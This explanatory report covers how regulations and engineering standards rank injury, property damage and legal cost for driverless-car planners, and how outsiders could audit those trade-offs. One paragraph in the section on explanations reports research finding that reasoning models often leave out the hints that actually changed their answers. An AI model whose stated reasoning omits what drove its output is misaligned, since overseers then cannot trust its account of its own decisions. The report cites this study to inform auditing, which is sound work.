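Liability law affects a planner indirectly, through what a company expects to pay after a crash. Other laws and standards state in advance what a driverless car must protect. They may rank one harm above another, set a numerical limit, or require a comparison with human drivers.

### The German ethics rules

The most detailed ranking comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister appointed. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Three of its 20 rules bear most directly on trade-offs:

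- **Rule 2:** The state may license automated cars only if they promise less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks".
- **Rule 7:** When harm is unavoidable, "the protection of human life enjoys top priority". Cars must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury.
- **Rule 9:** Cars may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, and may not offset victims against one another. People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

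The commission's explanation extends the ranking by putting death above injury and "highly developed" animals above simple property damage. The ranking doesn't include a company's legal costs.

The commission had doubts about putting property last. Damage to a road tanker could cause an oil spill, and other damage could black out a city. To minimise injuries consistently, a car would have to predict the injuries that follow from property damage. The commission kept the simple rule because it was technically feasible and would prevent the most accidents in most cases.

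The corrected result of Pickering and Burnham's worked example is to hit two pedestrians to spare two occupants. Rule 9 would forbid this if the pedestrians were bystanders.

The ban on offsetting victims is harder to apply to small changes in risk. The commission accepts that programming a car to reduce the number of victims could be justified if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. Goodall's planner does not lower everyone's risk equally, because it moves slightly away from trucks and towards small cars. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them.

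Rule 7 covers injuries that a car can prevent, but a planner compares probabilities, such as a 0.1 per cent and a 0.4 per cent chance of injury. If the rule applies to any difference in probability, then like any other strict priority, it requires the car to accept any amount of property damage for a tiny reduction in the risk of injury. Applying it only to large differences would require a threshold, and the commission doesn't suggest one.

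### What Germany made law

In 2021 Germany's parliament added rules for driverless cars to the road traffic act. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909) requires a collision-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take into account the importance of each, with "der Schutz menschlichen Lebens" (the protection of human life) having the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weight them by personal characteristics.

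This sets a priority but no number, and the section doesn't compare driverless cars with human drivers. It is also narrower than Rule 7, which puts all personal injury above property. The act puts life first, but if the choice is between a broken arm and a wrecked car, it only requires the system to consider the importance of each, though a court would probably give priority to preventing the injury.

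The act is much stricter about traffic law. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in the safest place it can find and switch on its hazard lights. It then proposes a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a person who can approve the manoeuvre if it doesn't endanger road safety. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out.

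If a van blocks the lane on a road with a solid centre line, a planner with a legal cost term could weigh the violation against its other costs and drive round the van. Under the German act, the car has to stop and wait for a person to decide, and it may block traffic in the meantime.

An amendment of 12 May 2026 also admits cars with EU type-approval (official approval of a vehicle design). It didn't change the rules on priority, which are worded the same in the Bundesministerium der Justiz edition of November 2023.

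### European and United Nations rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the type-approval of automated driving systems. As adopted, it also gives the highest priority to human life and bans weighting people by personal characteristics. A car may not prioritize protecting its occupants over protecting people outside it. This would rule out the Munich experiment's "selfish" planner, which counted only the car's own risk.

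The regulation also gives an indicative standard of one death per 10 million hours of operation, about a tenth of the rate that Mobileye's researchers assumed for human drivers. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the car poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. At 30 mph, 10 million hours is 300 million miles, so the figure can only describe a fleet over a long period. It doesn't limit the risk of a single manoeuvre, and it leaves out injuries and property damage.

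*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. According to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*, the amendment adds requirements for cars that park themselves and makes it possible to approve them for mass production. Until then, all fully automated cars came under a small-series scheme, which is limited to 1,500 registrations of each type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. The cap does not limit how much harm each car may do.

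The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The treaty behind such regulations gives governments six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before late December.

The forum's 2019 framework set the aim that automated cars should not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable crashes involving injury or death. The aim applies to each crash separately. It contains no ranking, number or explicit comparison with human drivers, and it leaves out crashes that damage only property. How cars should respond to animals is still debated. At the meeting that finalised the drafts, experts in GRVA, the forum's working party on automated vehicles, questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects.

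### British and American rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. But the standard doesn't specify what a careful driver would do when forced to hit either a parked car or a pedestrian. The Act also allows some risk of breaking traffic law, provided the risk is acceptably low. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

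In the United States, federal safety standards mainly cover equipment, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Driving behaviour falls under the general rule against defects that pose an "unreasonable risk" to safety. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that NHTSA applies this rule by looking for a specific behaviour or design fault that it can link to a pattern of incidents. One recall covered a driving automation system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. NHTSA has not historically considered whether a vehicle is safer than human drivers overall, so a good average record does not excuse a specific dangerous behaviour.

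States mostly regulate who may operate driverless cars and where. California's 2018 rules require manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to obey traffic law, except when breaking it is necessary to make the occupants or other road users safer. This allows a car to trade legal compliance for safety without asking a supervisor first, but the rules don't specify how large the safety benefit must be to justify a given violation. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Texas and Arizona also require driverless cars to be capable of obeying traffic law.

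| Rules | Priority | Numerical limit on harm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics rules | People, then animals, then property | None | Less harm than human driving |
| German road traffic act | Human life first | None | None |
| EU type-approval | Human life first | Suggested: one death per 10 million hours | Similar transport services |
| British Act | None | None | Careful and competent drivers |
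| US federal law | None | None | None; bans unreasonable risk |
| California rules | Safety may override traffic law | None | None |

### Property damage in engineering standards

Engineers also follow industry standards. The main standard for failures of a car's electronic systems, ISO 26262, defines harm as "physical injury or damage of persons". It grades the severity of a possible failure from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for injuries that are fatal or the victim may not survive. Engineers combine this grade with how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it to determine how rigorous the safety work must be.

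If a failure can only damage property, the standard grades it S0 and requires no special safety work. A $500 scrape and $500,000 of damage to an empty building get the same grade. A company that wants a threshold for property damage must therefore base it on something else, such as repair costs or insurance claims. The grading is also harder to apply to driverless cars because it considers control, which usually means a driver's ability to intervene.

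ISO 21448 uses the same definition of risk and covers hazards that arise even when nothing has failed, for example because a sensor's range is too short. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, is broader. Koopman and Widen point out that it counts harm to people, animals, property and the environment as losses. It also strongly recommends adding up all of a vehicle's risks, but a company needs a common scale to add property damage to injuries. UL 4600 leaves it to the company to define acceptable risk in its safety case, the structured argument that the car is safe enough.

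### Why a reporting threshold isn't a driving threshold

NHTSA's order on crash reporting sets the clearest dollar figure for property damage in US rules. Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, companies have had to report a minor crash involving an automated car only if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. Whatever the damage, they must report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

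The $1,000 threshold determines which crashes a company must report to NHTSA, but it doesn't measure how well the car drove. In the three-manoeuvre emergency, steering into the parked car would probably do thousands of dollars of damage, so the company would have to report it even though this manoeuvre carried the lowest risk of injury. A car that did $900 of damage to someone's door every day would be driving unacceptably, but each crash would fall below the threshold.

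The reporting threshold also applies to damage that has already happened, while a planner works with expected damage. A 1 in 100 chance of $50,000 in damage has an expected cost of $500. A planner that applied the $1,000 threshold to expected damage would ignore this risk, even though the crash, if it happened, would cause 50 times the threshold in damage. The threshold makes crash counts harder to compare over time, since reports may have fallen after June 2025 even if the cars drove no better.

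### The dispute over net risk

Rule 2 of the German ethics rules has influenced the car industry more than the other rules have. Under its "positive risk balance" standard, an automated car is acceptable if it causes less harm overall than human drivers would.

There is a strong case for judging cars by net risk. Roughly 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so cutting the death rate by 10 per cent across all driving would save about 4,000 lives a year. Those lives would be lost during any wait for a better car. In a 2017 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Groves argued on these grounds for allowing automated cars once they are modestly safer than human drivers. Judging by net risk also gives every victim equal weight, whoever was to blame.

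Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that a positive balance is necessary but argue that it is not sufficient. One of their objections concerns who bears the remaining risk. They quote Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the pedestrians had no say in the exchange. In their own, more extreme example, deaths fall by half but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus.

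Koopman and Widen also argue that a good average safety record can't excuse negligence. A person who has saved many lives is still guilty after running a red light and killing someone, and they think the same standard should apply to a computer driver. They also think companies should count crashes that were mostly someone else's fault. If robotaxis brake without warning and get hit from behind twice as often as other cars, every crash may be the following driver's fault, but more people still get hurt. They therefore want two comparisons with human drivers, one for at-fault crashes and one for all crashes. The academic benchmarks provide only the first, because they mostly ignore collisions that aren't the car's fault.

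Another objection to the comparison is that automated cars may be safer for reasons other than their self-driving software. Suppose they have 10 per cent fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. Switching on the self-driving software could then make the same car more dangerous, even though automated cars were still safer than average. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite Goodall's analysis of a driver-assistance feature, in which the adjusted crash rate was 11 per cent higher with the feature on than off.

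The type of road also affects the comparison. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A robotaxi that drives only on safe streets could have a lower death rate than the state average without driving any better than a person would on those streets.

Deaths are also too rare to measure quickly. Koopman and Widen give a US average of about one death per 74 million miles. When they wrote, each robotaxi company claimed perhaps one to three million miles. Waymo has since passed 200 million. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 2.7 deaths at the average rate, and would have a 7 per cent chance of causing none. So even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths, that would not quite meet the usual statistical standard for showing that they cause fewer than human drivers. Injuries and damage are more common,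 so they can be compared reliably much sooner.

These objections justify checking more than the average, but some proposed remedies are hard to apply as strict limits. Koopman and Widen want no net transfer of risk to vulnerable groups, and list children, older people, cyclists, road workers and several others. If a regulator checked 20 groups, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one group appeared worse off by luck alone. The regulator would need to decide how large an increase in risk counts, and how many lives saved elsewhere could justify it. Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding risk transfer may limit the technology's total safety benefit.

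They also suggest a simple rule for emergencies. Once a car is reasonably likely to hurt someone, it may try to reduce the harm but may not endanger anyone who was not already at risk. In the three-manoeuvre emergency, this would rule out crossing the centre line if someone were coming the other way, but allow the car to hit an empty parked car. Applying the rule requires a threshold for "reasonably likely", and it isn't clear whether the 2 per cent risk of serious injury from braking would meet it.

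### No rate of exchange

None of the provisions described here sets a rate of exchange between injury, property damage and legal cost. In the three-manoeuvre emergency, the choice between braking and hitting the parked car depended on whether a serious injury was priced below or above about $605,000. A company in Britain or the United States could choose a price above or below that figure, though regulators might object later if the choice led to a pattern of injuries.

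The German and EU priorities narrow the choice more, because they favour hitting the parked car if the pedestrian's life is at risk. But they can't apply to every tiny difference in risk, and neither law specifies how small a risk must be before a car may trade it against property damage. They also don't specify how much damage a car may cause to avoid a minor injury, or how to weigh damage against a fine.

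Koopman and Widen describe two general tests that come closer to setting a rate for trading money against safety: the American test of unreasonable risk and the British requirement to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, both depend on whether a company could have reduced a particular risk further at reasonable cost. This requires some comparison of money with safety, but neither test specifies how much a company must spend for a given reduction in risk.

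The US government officially values a statistical life at $14.2 million. Federal agencies use this figure to judge whether a proposed regulation is worth its cost. No federal rule requires a company to use it in a planner, or sets a minimum for the value the company does use.

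## Can an outsider check how the trade-off was made?

Regulators, insurers and injured people's lawyers can see what a car did, but they usually can't see which other manoeuvres its software evaluated or how much injury, property damage and legal cost it predicted for each. To check the trade-off, an auditor needs enough of this information to repeat the calculation.

### A one-page decision record

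This invented record covers the three-manoeuvre emergency. The company prices a serious injury at $1,000,000 and also caps the injury risk at 0.5 per cent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 4 September 2026, 15:12:08.3, Mill Street (25 mph limit) |
| Software and map | Planner 7.2.1, map 318, both archived |
| Situation | Pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, car travelling at 24 mph |
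| Injury | Chance of a MAIS3+ injury to anyone, inside or outside the car |
| Damage | Expected repair costs for all owners |
| Legal cost | Expected fines, defence costs, punitive damages and sanctions, without compensation |
| Risk measure | Average |
| Weights | $1,000,000 per serious injury, 1 for each dollar of damage or legal cost |
| Threshold | Injury risk of 0.5%, binding if any option meets it |
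| Option 1: brake in lane | 2.0%, $500, $1,000. Over the threshold |
| Option 2: steer into parked car | 0.1%, $9,000, $4,000. Total $14,000 |
| Option 3: cross the centre line | 0.4%, $300, $12,000. Total $16,300 |
| Discarded before scoring | Steer onto the pavement (outside the drivable area) |
| Choice and reason | Option 2, the lowest total within the threshold |
| What would change it | A price below about $233,000 per injury would select option 3 |
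| Outcome | Hit an empty parked car at 9 mph, nobody hurt, repairs $7,400 |

An auditor can redo this sum by hand. Even if the company left out the weights, the auditor could work out a minimum for the price it puts on an injury from the car's choice. The threshold rules out braking, so hitting the parked car rather than crossing the centre line shows that the price is above about $233,000. Without the threshold, the same choice would show that it is above $605,000. Records of other emergencies would narrow the range.

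An outsider can check the trade-off only if the record includes the rejected options and defines each cost. Waymo's recall report on the Phoenix pole crash mentions a low damage score but doesn't give the scale, so nobody outside the company can tell how low it was.

An audit of software version 7.2.1 is weak evidence about version 7.3, and the difference matters because every car in a fleet runs the same planner. Koopman and Widen warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it.

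The company writes the record, so an auditor also needs a way to catch wrong entries. One check is to rerun the archived software on the stored sensor data and see whether it produces the same options and costs. Another is to compare estimates with outcomes over many records, because a single crash can't show whether a small estimated risk was accurate. If the planner gave each of 10,000 manoeuvres a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious injury, about ten should have done so.

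A planner that replans every tenth of a second makes 36,000 choices an hour, far too many for an auditor to review. A company could keep full records of crashes, hard braking and broken traffic rules, plus a random sample of everything else. Without the random sample, the auditor would miss the small changes in speed and distance where most trade-offs happen.

### What existing methods can show

None of the usual ways of checking a self-driving car provides all of this.

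| Method | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case under UL 4600 | The company's definition of acceptable risk and its evidence for meeting it | Why the car chose a particular manoeuvre |
| IEEE 7001 | How much information the company makes available, and to whom | Whether the trade-off is acceptable |
| Event recorder | What the car did, and sometimes what it sensed | Rejected options and their costs |
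| Rule-level explanation | Which rule decided between two options | Whether the estimates were right |
| Scenario test | How the car behaves in chosen situations | The weights behind the behaviour |

A safety case could include the weights and the reasons for them, so an assessor could question both. But two companies with different definitions of acceptable risk could both conform to UL 4600 while giving injury very different weights.

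IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems, sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, such as users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A high level doesn't show that the trade-off is acceptable, because a company could reach one while openly valuing a serious injury at $10,000.

Ordinary event recorders save a few seconds of data such as speed and braking. California requires companies that deploy driverless cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. Developers' own logs can contain much more. In the Tempe case, the NTSB used Uber's data to reconstruct how the software classified the pedestrian and when it suppressed braking.

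Rule-level explanations come closest to giving a reason for a choice. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* proves that if a rejected trajectory beats the best one on some rule, it must do worse on another rule that doesn't rank lower, so the explanation can name both rules. Suppose the car's first priority is to avoid an injury risk above 0.5 per cent, followed by legal cost and then damage. The car rejects crossing the centre line because doing so would save $8,700 in damage but add $8,000 in legal cost, which ranks higher.

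To check that explanation, an auditor needs each rule's measure of violation, risk measure, threshold and rank. The explanation is correct, but it omits that crossing the centre line is also four times as likely to injure someone seriously, which most people would want to know. Both risks are below the threshold, so the difference doesn't affect the decision.

### Asking drivers which manoeuvre is better

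To judge a ranking, as well as check that the car followed it, an auditor needs something to compare the ranking with, such as public opinion. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of simulated videos in which a car handled the same situation in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. Most of the researchers worked at Motional.

Sixty-five people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs of videos drawn from 92 scenarios. Participants had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America.

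More than nine in ten people agreed on 45 per cent of the pairs, while the split was 60 to 40 or closer on 11 per cent. The median participant agreed with the crowd's overall preference 84.1 per cent of the time, so even a perfect model of the crowd would often fail to match individuals' choices.

Experts had ranked 14 driving rules in a rulebook without seeing these answers. The rulebook left 118 pairs undecided, and a small model trained on the answers settled those.

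| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Expert rulebook, with a small model for undecided pairs | 78.4% |
| Weighted sum fitted to the answers | 79.1% |
| Random forest (a more complex model) fitted to the answers | 82.3% |

The expert ranking did about as well as weights fitted to the survey. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 people preferred the collision with the vehicle. Both fitted models made the serious mistake of scoring the collision with the pedestrian as the better outcome. Only about 14 per cent of the pairs included any collision, so the models were fitted mostly to milder trade-offs. The rulebook can't make this mistake, because it puts avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists above everything else.

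Strict ranking failed in a different case, where one car passed very close to a vehicle on its right and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks staying on the correct side above keeping clear of other vehicles, but all 14 people preferred the car that strayed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher-ranked rule if it is smaller than a threshold learned from such data.

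Surveys like this could help set thresholds for ordinary driving, such as how much room to leave when passing a pedestrian. They are a poor way to decide how much weight an injury should get, because participants compared finished videos and never had to choose between a small chance of harm and a repair bill. The videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened. The scenarios also had no cyclists, traffic lights or bad weather, and the sample excluded people who don't drive, even though these people bear part of the risk.

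*DriveJudge* (2026) reports that many pairs in DriveCritic, another preference dataset, had no clear human preference, and removes them to get a cleaner test. Removing them makes sense for comparing scoring methods, but a regulator setting priorities should keep them, because they show where the public has no settled view for the regulator to adopt.

### Testing planners against a ranking

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that combines a ranking of driving rules with simulated driving tests. Its 19 rules are in ranked groups, with avoiding collisions at the top and progress and comfort at the bottom. Users can reorder the groups, for example to rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road for an ambulance.

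The ranking agreed with 80.9 per cent of the Reasonable Crowd answers in a first check that left out progress and comfort. Agreement rose to about 86 per cent when the order of the groups below collisions could vary between scenarios. The higher figure probably overstates how well the method works, because it seems to use the same answers to choose each order and to test it.

In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The standard ranking favoured changing lanes to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people considered who had caused the car and pedestrians to be so close.

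Changing how a rule is defined can change the explanation for a choice without changing the choice. The benchmark normally uses the car's future path to decide whether another vehicle is in front or to one side. When the researchers used the direction the car was facing instead, the preferred trajectory changed in only 23 pairs, but the rule that decided the comparison changed in 251. Two auditors using slightly different definitions could therefore agree on nearly every choice and still give different reasons for about one in seven.

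The driving tests cover 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Chang and colleagues tested two planners from research software, neither from a robotaxi. One followed a given path using hand-written control rules, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning. Each drove every scenario 30 times, while a search program varied details such as speeds to provoke violations.

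The severity score gives each broken rule a weight of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of rules ranked below it. Breaking one rule therefore counts for more than breaking all the lower-ranked rules together. The total is then scaled so that 1 means the car broke every rule.

| Scenarios | Runs with a violation, hand-written | Runs with a violation, learned | Average severity, hand-written | Average severity, learned |
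|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The learned planner did slightly worse in common scenarios and much better in near-accidents, presumably because the other planner had to stay on its path. An overall average would hide this difference. The percentages aren't crash rates, since the search was designed to find failures and a violation can be minor.

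The severity score has its own hidden trade-offs. It counts which rules the car broke but not by how much, so a light touch and a fatal impact score the same. Averaging the score across runs also turns the ranking back into weights. If every rule has its own rank, breaking one rule in one run counts the same as breaking the next rule down in two runs.

The individual runs are more useful to an auditor than the averages because they can show which rules the planner broke when it avoided a crash. In one scenario, a car was going straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turned left. The two collided in one run, but in another the car avoided the collision by swerving onto the wrong side of the road and out of the drivable area.

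### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the weights

Suppose an auditor stages the three-manoeuvre emergency in a simulator, with no cap on injury risk, and the car brakes. It may have braked because the company prices an injury below $605,000, or because the company prices one at $1,000,000 but estimates the injury risk of braking at 1.2 per cent instead of 2.0. Or the planner may never have generated either of the two steering options, leaving braking as the only choice. These faults need different repairs, and the auditor can't tell from the test alone which one made the car brake.

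Real driving is just as ambiguous. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and they interpret this as prioritising comfort over staying on the correct side of the road. They may be right, but deep water can also hide a pothole or make a car lose grip, so a planner designed only for safety might have made the same manoeuvre.

A company with a hand-written planner can show how it made the trade-off by disclosing the weights it gave to injury, property damage and legal cost, but an end-to-end network has no explicit weights of this kind. Its developer could instead log the candidate trajectories and use separate software to estimate the injury, property damage and legal cost of each. An auditor could then compare the trajectories using a rulebook, a stated ranking of priorities that works with any kind of planner. This would show whether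 the network's choice fitted the ranking, but not whether the network used anything like it to choose.

Another approach is to build a system that produces explanations of its decisions. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) built CW-Net, which explains a neural planner's behaviour through concepts people can understand. They ran it on a real self-driving car and found that the explanations refined the driver's mental model of the car. Such explanations can help someone who may have to take over to predict what the car will do, but they may not show the rate at which it trades injury against damage.

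Newer driving models generate explanations in words. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) produces a short chain of reasoning along with its trajectory, and its developers used reinforcement learning to make the two more consistent. Consistency matters because if the stated reason is "yielding to the cyclist" and the car then speeds up, the system is faulty. But even when the two match, the reason may not have caused the trajectory.

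Experiments on language models show that a plausible explanation can leave out what changed the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Neither is a driving model, and both are now old, so the figures don't carry over to cars.

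An auditor with access to the software can test a stated reason by changing the scene. If the stated reason for slowing is a cyclist, the auditor can remove the cyclist and run the scene again. If the car still slows by the same amount, the cyclist probably wasn't the cause. The auditor can also vary the cost of one option until the choice changes, which gives an estimate of the exchange rate in that scene, though with a learned planner the rate may be different in another scene.

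### When a written trade-off becomes evidence

A company that keeps decision records also creates evidence for anyone who sues it. General Motors (GM) learned this from a memo that the engineer Edward Ivey wrote in 1973. He valued each death in a fuel fire at $200,000 and estimated that preventing these deaths was worth spending $2.20 per new car.

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury heard the case of six people who were severely burned when a speeding drunk driver hit their 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind. Their lawyers said moving the fuel tank away from the bumper would have removed the risk for $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the trial judge later cut to about $1.1 billion. In *Corporate risk analysis*, the economist Kip Viscusi attributes the award partly to General Motors having done an explicit analysis.

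The analysis was also bad because it valued each death at only $200,000. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, points out that this was roughly what courts awarded for a death, which mainly reflects lost income. At $7 million, the value of a statistical life in research from around the time of the trial, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 per car. On the same figures, moving the tank was worthwhile if preventing a death was valued at more than about $780,000. The case alone can't show whether the jury punished GM for pricing lives or for pricing them too low.

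Viscusi ran experiments to try to separate the two. In the first, 489 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had decided not to spend $40 million on a safer electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life. Different groups read different accounts of how the carmaker had made that decision. A second experiment, with 206 people, added two more accounts.

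| What the company had done | In favour of punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per life, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per life, NHTSA's value at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company didn't use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

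The company that used the government's value faced a median award ten times that of the company that did no analysis. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the $3 million as a starting point and went higher to send a stronger signal. Explaining the purpose of the analysis brought the award back down to $1 million, the same as for a company that had done no analysis.

These were individuals answering a survey about an invented case, whereas a real jury hears both sides and deliberates. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun finds the result unsurprising, given the public anger when Ford's cost-benefit analysis for the Pinto came out. Better instructions may not help much, since mock jurors in another experiment were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards (Viscusi 2002, *Punitive Damages*). Viscusi's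 *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that a sample of state judges made fewer errors than jurors.

A decision record would give a lawyer similar material. Suppose the car had crossed the centre line and badly injured someone. The record would show that hitting the parked car would have cut the injury risk from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent for only $700 more. A jury would naturally compare the $700 with the injured person in court. When the planner made the choice, however, the $700 would have bought a reduction of only 0.3 percentage points, which works out to about $233,000 per injury avoided. The argument should be about that figure, though a company might still deserve blame for refusing to spend that much.

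Companies can reduce this legal exposure by not logging rejected options, or by using a neural network whose trade-offs nobody has written down. They may therefore have a legal incentive to choose the designs that are hardest to audit. Viscusi thinks something similar happened at GM. The company's 315-page report on a defective ignition switch, which had caused at least 13 deaths, mentions no study weighing cost against safety, and GM had told its officials to avoid the word "defect". Fear of juries is a plausible explanation, but a poorly run company might not have done such studies anyway.

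### Ways to protect the record

Viscusi proposes a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. A company's cost-benefit analysis of a safety measure would qualify if it followed federal methods and used the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. If the measure had failed the cost-benefit test, the company could show the analysis to a jury, but the injured person's lawyers could not introduce it. A company that skipped a measure that passed would get no protection. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with the department, which could review and approve them.

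A self-driving car company could give a regulator most of what it needs for an audit by filing its cost definitions, weights and thresholds before release, and its decision records afterwards. But a company can use the official price of a life and still underestimate the chance of hitting someone, so any legal protection for these records should depend on the regulator being able to rerun the software. The protection should not cover sensor data or the facts of a crash, which injured people need to prove their case. It should also lapse if the company leaves something out, as Cruise did when it failed to tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

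A cost-benefit test, like a net risk figure, doesn't account for who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 report for the European Commission which recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if total harm falls. A regulator that adopted this principle would need the filing to list injury risk separately for each category.

Official values would leave the company one less choice to make and make different planners easier to compare. They would have to cover injuries as well as deaths and specify whether to include lost quality of life, since including it or not determines whether the car brakes or hits the parked car. Official values might reduce the conflict, but they would not be enough to protect a company in court, because the mock jurors made their highest awards against the company that used an official value. The safety change in Viscusi's experiment cost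 $4 million per life saved. Even after inflation, it would easily pass the cost-benefit test at today's official value of $14.2 million, so a company following official guidance would have made the change.

A no-blame investigation looks for the cause of a crash without deciding who pays. The NTSB already works this way, and US law bars its reports from civil suits for damages, although its investigators' factual findings can be admissible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Such a body can learn a lot when a company hands over its data, as the Tempe investigation showed.

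But the NTSB investigates few road crashes. A planner that passes cyclists slightly too closely might run for millions of miles before it causes a crash that anyone investigates. To find that trade-off earlier, investigators would need the power to examine random samples of uneventful driving.
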